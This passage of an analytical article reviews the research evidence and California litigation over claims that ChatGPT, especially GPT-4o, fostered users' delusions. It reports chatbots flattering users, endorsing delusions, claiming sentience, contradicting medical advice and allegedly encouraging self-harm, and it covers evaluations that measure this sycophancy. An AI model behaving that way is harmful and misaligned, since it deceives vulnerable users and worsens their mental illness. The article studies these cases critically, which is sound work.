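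Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 people whose chatbot use was harmless. The researchers judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18, so the higher share of first episodes doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots caused them. Most of the patients also had a psychiatric history of some kind. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode had too.

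Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Those months make up more than half of the study period, and ChatGPT's audience was growing throughout, so the timing is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it seems. The notes named ChatGPT in only 15 cases. Bergson and colleagues state that their design cannot establish causation.

Østergaard's group ran a similar search in Denmark. Among nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, it found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they probably missed cases of both kinds. The group says it has not shown a direct causal link.

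Case reports give more detail about individuals, but the causes are often hard to separate. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but attributes his episode to substances. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) collects 35 reported cases in which symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use, though timing alone cannot show which of these cases would have happened anyway.

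### Heavy users and the 0.07% estimate

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey in which 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 completed a questionnaire that screens for early signs of psychosis. The average distress score was 13.9 among those who had used generative AI and 13.1 among those who never had, a difference well within chance.

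However, 22% of AI users with elevated scores used it several times a day, compared with 10% of those with low scores. Buck and Maheux cannot tell whether heavy use brings on symptoms or people with symptoms turn to chatbots for support. Those at elevated risk more often reported using chatbots for support.

Brooks's lawyers allege that the risk rises with the length of uninterrupted exposure. Buck and Maheux found no clear difference in session length between the two groups, but they only compared sessions above and below 30 minutes, so their finding offers little evidence about a man who spent 14 hours a day with ChatGPT.

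The same problem of direction affects OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI published the estimate in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025, ten days before the suits. It cautioned that its figures were rough and its risk categories overlapped, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

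OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 includes everyone who showed signs, whatever the cause, so it is not the number of people ChatGPT has harmed. If 0.1% of adults showed such signs in any week, with or without chatbots, the expected number among ChatGPT users would be 800,000, which is more than OpenAI's estimate. If the ordinary rate were 0.02%, the expected number would be 160,000, and the estimate would exceed it by 400,000. Part of that excess might still come from ill people using ChatGPT more. Without the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, the estimate can't be used to tell whether ChatGPT makes these signs more common.

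Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's, but the comparison is weak. They counted diagnosed patients at one medical centre over more than three years, while OpenAI counted possible signs among users in one week. OpenAI's figure is also five times as large.

Brooks's lawyers also misstate the estimate. They write that 0.07% of users show signs of "mania, psychosis or acute suicidal ideation", but OpenAI counted suicidal users separately, at 0.15%. The lawyers give the 0.15% figure correctly in their next sentence.

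### Flattery and "aberrant salience"

Chat logs can show what chatbots said during a user's delusion. Moore and colleagues obtained logs from 19 people reportedly harmed psychologically by chatbots, and used an AI model to label the 391,562 messages. In a sample, the labels matched human judgement 78% of the time. The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Nine of the 19 users had developed pseudoscientific theories, including one about faster-than-light travel, so Brooks's and Irwin's delusions belong to a recognisable type.

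The logs cannot be used to estimate how often such flattery does no harm, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm, many of them from a support group, and left out logs without signs of delusion. The participants are anonymous and some had already appeared in the press, so Brooks or Irwin could be among them.

An experiment is a better way to find a cause. Brooks's lawyers describe one in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. They call it "OpenAI's own research", but this appears to be a mistake, because the description matches a study by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. The attribution matters because research by OpenAI would be evidence that the company knew of the danger. The experiment supports the claim that flattery can change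 how people judge themselves, but being stubborn in a conflict is very different from psychosis.

The lawyers' account of how ChatGPT produces delusions relies on "aberrant salience", which means attaching great importance to neutral or irrelevant things. Psychiatrists connect it with disturbed signalling by dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. On this theory, a person feels that ordinary events are full of meaning and adopts a delusion to explain the feeling.

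Aberrant salience is an established theory of psychosis, but the lawyers themselves make the connection to chatbots. They write that the disturbed signalling is "believed to occur with certain AI chatbot and social media usage" and cite a paper from 2012, ten years before ChatGPT existed. They cite a 2021 review of brain scans in schizophrenia for the suggestion that chatbots aggravate aberrant salience. Neither Bergson's team nor Moore's measured salience or dopamine. *Characterizing the spiral* discusses possible mechanisms but acknowledges that little is known about the exact ones.

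Something similar may have happened in Madden's case. If ChatGPT did interpret the squiggle in her eye as her third eye opening, it attached significance to a neutral event, and her lawyers can show this from the transcript without relying on brain science.

### How rival and newer chatbots behave

If every chatbot would have encouraged Brooks, it is harder to argue that OpenAI had a safer design available. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman tested two other chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, for their August 2025 investigation in *The New York Times*. They gave both long excerpts from Brooks's chats, including one in which he wrote that he had never doubted ChatGPT and had not eaten that day. Both responded much as ChatGPT had. The newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, so it had no obvious reason to favor the company. It disclosed the lawsuit in the article,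 which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

Gemini had none of Brooks's conversation history with ChatGPT when it broke his delusion. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that what they are saying has become absurd, according to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025).

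Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of long conversations more systematically in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. They gave five models the same escalating delusional conversation at three lengths, and human raters scored the answers. Gemini 3 Pro, which encouraged the simulated delusional user, was in the high-risk group with GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. 404 Media names the two safer models as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. However, the researchers used only one conversation.

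Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions. They took 589 extracts of up to about 20 messages, gave each model the conversation up to a message from the user, and had another model judge the reply. They counted a reply as delusional if, for example, it endorsed a delusion, claimed sentience or invented abilities:

| Model | Replies judged delusional |
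|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo's figure is the most useful one for the plaintiffs because OpenAI released that model before GPT-4o, so it already had a model that was less prone to this behaviour. GPT-4 Turbo was not safer in every way, since it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 13.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

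GPT-4o did much better in the retest than the chatbots had in the original conversations. One reason is that the researchers had picked out especially bad passages, so almost any new attempt would look better. They also suggest that the test lacked features ChatGPT had in normal use, such as its standing instructions and its memory of other conversations. If memory explains part of the gap, that would support the plaintiffs' complaint about the memory feature, but nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

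Even GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies rose by about four percentage points with each additional 100 messages in the chat history. In another comparison, adding 350 messages, fewer than Irwin sent in a day, increased failures to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

OpenAI and Google helped fund this research, and Brooks helped the team find participants for the earlier study that supplied the conversations.

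### From groups of users to one plaintiff

Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a kind of harm, from individual causation, whether it harmed this person. On general causation, the studies offer more support for the claim that chatbots worsen psychosis than for the claim that they cause it in healthy people. Evidence of worsening may be enough for liability, because a "substantial factor" need not be the only cause, and a defendant who aggravates an existing illness can be liable for the aggravation. But the plaintiffs' lawyers say that none of the three had any history of mental illness, which commits them to the second, less supported claim.

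Group statistics can show what probably caused one person's illness only if the effect is large. If heavy chatbot use more than doubled the risk of psychosis, then most heavy users who became psychotic would have stayed well without it, and a court could find that this was probably true of a particular user. Nobody has measured that risk. The closest figures come from Buck and Maheux, who found elevated scores in 47% of people who used AI several times a day and 26% of less frequent users. Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would explain fewer than half of the elevated scores among the frequent users, and people can have elevated scores without being psychotic.

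The plaintiffs' own records therefore matter more. Irwin has a psychiatrist's opinion that AI was the likely cause, and his messages surged just before he first went to hospital. But the Tech Justice Law Project says he returned to ChatGPT on 26 July after about two months away. If so, he was not using it when he relapsed on 28 June and again by 25 July. ChatGPT may have started an illness that then continued without it, or the illness may have had another cause. His doctors will have to explain which is more likely.

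Brooks gave up his belief soon after Gemini contradicted it, which should not happen with a delusion as the DSM-5 defines it. A Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed his chats for *The New York Times* saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but the therapist he began seeing that July did not think he was psychotic or delusional. If the therapist is right, the term "AI-related delusional disorder" does not apply to him.

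That could make causation easier for him to prove. He kept asking ChatGPT whether his theory was real, it kept saying yes, and he stopped believing it when another source disagreed. A jury could follow this in the transcript without psychiatric expertise. But the less ill he was, the weaker his claim to damages.

Research currently helps Madden's case the least, because her lawyers have not given a diagnosis or the date of her first symptoms. Without both, no expert can say whether she became ill before or after she began asking ChatGPT about spirituality.

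## 2026: the coordinated case and OpenAI's defences

Brooks, Irwin and Madden filed in two counties, but one judge in San Francisco now manages all three cases. On 14 November 2025, eight days after filing seven cases, including these three, their lawyers asked the Judicial Council of California to coordinate them with an eighth, *Raine v. OpenAI*, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The lawyers estimated that preparing the eight cases for trial would require testimony from at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and said they were investigating dozens of similar claims.

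OpenAI supported the petition. The Raine family opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Stephen Murphy heard the arguments on 30 January 2026 and granted the petition on 3 February, joining 12 cases under the number JCCP 5431 (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases, perhaps because the lawyers had also submitted a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton. Murphy left that suit out because he had no evidence that the lawyers had given proper notice of it.

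Murphy also stayed (paused) the cases until a permanent judge took over. During the stay, nobody could challenge the complaints or file motions about evidence, but the parties still had to negotiate over evidence requests they had already made. OpenAI had asked for a stay. The Raines objected, perhaps because they had sued first and had the most to lose from a delay.

In March the Judicial Council agreed to coordinate an initial ten cases, according to *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026). On 4 August, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026) reported that Ethan Schulman, the permanent judge, had appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. He warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate.

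By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court seems not to have ruled on the merits by then, and there is no public sign of a master complaint, a test trial or a settlement.

### What coordination decides

Coordination has one judge oversee evidence gathering and rule on motions before trial. It spares OpenAI's staff from testifying repeatedly about the same events and prevents judges in different counties from reaching opposite conclusions on the same legal question. The claims stay separate, unlike in a class action. Each plaintiff must still prove an injury and its cause, and the cases can be tried individually.

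The most important early ruling would probably be on a demurrer, a defendant's request to dismiss a claim that fails in law even if the alleged facts are true. If Schulman accepted that strict liability does not apply to ChatGPT, Brooks would lose his first two claims, and the other plaintiffs would lose the same claims. Brooks would still have to prove his allegations if Schulman rejected the argument.

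The plaintiffs' lawyers argued for coordination by telling the court that all eight original cases involved "the same version" of ChatGPT. That wording may hurt their case, because OpenAI had withdrawn the April update before Brooks's crisis began.

Judges in mass litigation often pick a few cases for early trials. The plaintiffs' lead lawyers might prefer to start with a case involving a death, since a jury would need less persuading that the harm was serious. A verdict in that case would not normally bind Brooks, Irwin or Madden, but it would affect any settlement OpenAI might offer them.

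### Whether ChatGPT is a product

OpenAI has raised this defence in the coordinated cases, calling ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Strict liability covers defective products, so those claims could depend on whether the court treats ChatGPT as a product or a service. The proceeding's official title, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, does not settle that question.

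Courts in California have disagreed about how to decide whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a state judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because Facebook was "more akin to a service". That same year, a federal judge handling claims that social media had harmed teenagers declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each disputed function was a product. The federal judge's approach would help Brooks, because he could challenge ChatGPT's memory feature or its lack of an automatic stop without showing that ChatGPT as a whole is a product.

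The Meta decision suggests that OpenAI could use the service argument against negligent design claims as well as strict liability claims. Some later plaintiffs have prepared for this. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of "negligent undertaking", which means carelessly performing a service that is supposed to protect someone. That claim does not require a product, though Lines would need to show that OpenAI had taken on the job of protecting him.

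### The Garcia ruling

The plaintiffs' best precedent is Megan Garcia's Florida lawsuit against Character.AI. She sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after becoming intensely attached to one of the company's chatbots. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, explains that Conway treated the app as a product only for claims that arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it.

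Conway drew on two earlier cases. In one, a court held that the video game *Mortal Kombat* was not a product because the alleged harm came from its expressive ideas. In the other, a court treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver. Conway also allowed the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger.

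Sycophancy is hard to place on either side of Conway's line. ChatGPT allegedly harmed Brooks through what it told him, which looks like expression. But OpenAI's choice of reward signals had made flattery more likely, whatever the subject, before he typed anything. His lawyers' best argument is that the defect lies in those training choices, not in the theory of chronoarithmics. OpenAI can answer that it could correct the alleged defect only by changing what ChatGPT says.

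According to the National Law Review, it may be hard to trace a harmful reply to a particular design decision, or to propose a safer design, because developers do not program a chatbot's individual sentences. The April rollback is a good answer to this, since OpenAI recognised the problem and restored an earlier model without needing to explain every flattering sentence.

### The First Amendment

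Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, comparing the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and games. Conway held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not ready to hold that the output was speech, and wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Futurism reported. The company could still make a better argument later.

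The free speech group FIRE backed an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that civil liability can threaten speech as government regulation does. Conway refused permission for the appeal in July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. No higher court reviewed her reasoning, and no jury heard the evidence. Schulman may find the ruling persuasive but does not have to follow it.

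Brooks's lawyers expected OpenAI to make First Amendment arguments against their complaints. OpenAI appears to have made such arguments in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, a federal suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and gave him information he used to plan it. She replies that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

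The free speech defence may be a greater threat to the injunction Brooks wants than to his claim for damages. A court order forbidding ChatGPT to give false or misleading advice would directly restrict what it can tell people. An order to publish safety tests or interrupt very long sessions would be easier to defend as a rule about how OpenAI runs its business, although a compulsory warning can also raise free speech questions.

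### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of content someone else provided, which is why people usually cannot sue a social network over a user's post. In May 2026 the National Law Review said AI companies might raise it as a defence, but OpenAI does not appear to have relied on it against Brooks, Irwin or Madden. Joshi's lawyers tried to rebut it in advance.

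OpenAI's difficulty is that ChatGPT writes its own replies. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* sets out the likely counterargument, that a chatbot resembles a search engine or a summarising tool because it draws on existing text. That comparison might work for a summary of a news article, but it poorly describes Brooks's conversations, in which ChatGPT coined the name "chronoarithmics" and reported simulations that no third party had supplied. OpenAI could point out that Brooks provided the original idea, but he is suing over ChatGPT's response to it.

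### Duty, misuse and prior illness

OpenAI has argued in the Florida State case that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that would have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is stronger there than it would be against Brooks, Irwin and Madden, because courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for a customer's crime. These three plaintiffs were customers themselves, and they allege that ChatGPT harmed them directly.

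The plaintiffs would still have to show what OpenAI knew about delusions in particular. A ruling in a related federal case suggests why. Soelberg's estate sued over his suicide, separately from the bank's suit over his mother's death, and OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the estate's case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

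According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Seeborg wrote that OpenAI's knowledge of the risk that Soelberg would hurt himself might differ from its knowledge of the risk to his mother. He was not deciding whether either claim was valid. By the same logic, internal warnings about suicide might not prove that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could sustain a delusion. Users' reports in late April that ChatGPT was endorsing delusions would be better evidence, because they came before Brooks's crisis and the worst of Irwin's.

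In November 2025, OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit, one of the coordinated cases, by attributing Adam's death at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT and noting that he had had suicidal thoughts for years. The Raines dispute that account. The misuse argument would be weaker against Brooks, because ChatGPT had encouraged his heavy use.

Prior illness could matter more, especially for Irwin, whose saved memory mentions "deep depression". It could reduce the damages even if it did not defeat his claim, because OpenAI would owe nothing for the part of his illness he would have suffered anyway.

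### The terms of use

OpenAI's terms of use require most users to take disputes to arbitration, a private process with no jury, unless they opt out soon after opening an account. The terms also cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or the fees the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. At the standard price of $20 a month, the cap would be about $240 for Irwin and $100 for Brooks, who had only just subscribed, both less than the cost of a day in a psychiatric unit.

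The terms are a bigger obstacle for these three plaintiffs than for the bereaved families, because Brooks, Irwin and Madden presumably accepted them when they opened their accounts. Parents suing over a child's death can argue that they themselves never agreed to the terms.

The three plaintiffs have good arguments against the liability cap. California does not let a company use a contract to excuse its own fraud or wilful injury. Its courts have also generally refused to enforce terms that limit strict liability when a defective product injures a consumer, so it also matters here whether ChatGPT is a product. Arbitration is a more serious obstacle, but a company can lose the right to it by litigating in court first. OpenAI relied on the liability limits in its terms when it answered the Raines' lawsuit. It also supported coordinating the cases in court, and there is no public sign that it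 has tried to move Brooks's, Irwin's or Madden's case to arbitration.

### Later suits over delusions and mental health

Several people who survived have sued since November 2025. Darian DeCruise, a college student, alleges that ChatGPT told him he was meant for greatness before he became psychotic. His suit, filed in San Diego, was among the twelve that Murphy joined. It describes grandiose ideas like those in Brooks's and Irwin's suits. If the same pattern recurs among unrelated users, that would support the claim that ChatGPT's design contributed to their delusions.

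Paul Hebert sued on 6 May 2026 without a lawyer, after firms representing other plaintiffs did not take his case. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* describes his 54-page complaint. He says ChatGPT harmed him between March and August 2025, and that in May 2025 it told him to lock down his home while he had a gun. Because the alleged harm began in March, the April update cannot explain all of it. If his account is right, it supports the argument that GPT-4o was dangerous even without that update.

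Hebert also says he sent OpenAI four written notices about suicide between June and August 2025 and got no reply. The notices would help show what the company knew while he was still being harmed, which Brooks's later emails cannot do.

*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, July 2026) reported a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* probably describes the same case, in which ChatGPT allegedly drove the man deeper into delusions he had shared with it. He needs to prove only that ChatGPT worsened an existing illness, which is the better-supported claim, but his doctors will have to separate ChatGPT's effect from the ordinary course of bipolar disorder.

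States have also taken up the theory. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their states' courts on 14 October 2026, as Florida had in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and they list encouraging delusions among the harms. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to make them dependent. Because their main claim is about deception, they may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any one person's breakdown.

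### OpenAI's changes and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI has answered the delusion suits mostly by pointing to newer safeguards. After a woman alleged that ChatGPT had fed her stalker's delusions, the company said it had suspended the relevant accounts. It also said it had kept improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and "de-escalate conversations", and was working with mental health clinicians, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The wording is close to that of its response to the original seven suits.

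OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had announced the decision on 29 January, the day before the coordination hearing, and gave low demand as the reason, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The withdrawal is therefore not an admission that GPT-4o was unsafe.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o weakens the case for an injunction, which is meant to prevent future harm. OpenAI can argue that a court need not order changes to a model that ChatGPT users can no longer select. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI has brought GPT-4o back before. It replaced the model in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers within days, after they complained. The plaintiffs can add that even GPT-5.4 gave some delusional replies when Moore and colleagues tested it.

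Several of the orders Brooks wants, including those for warnings, audits and the publication of safety tests, do not depend on GPT-4o. Deleting models built from users' chats would also be less disruptive now that few people would miss GPT-4o.

Brooks's lawyers may want to show a jury that OpenAI retired GPT-4o. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove negligence, so that companies are not discouraged from taking them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. If Schulman lets the strict liability claims go to trial and accepts that removing GPT-4o was a safety measure, the jury could therefore hear about the removal on those claims.
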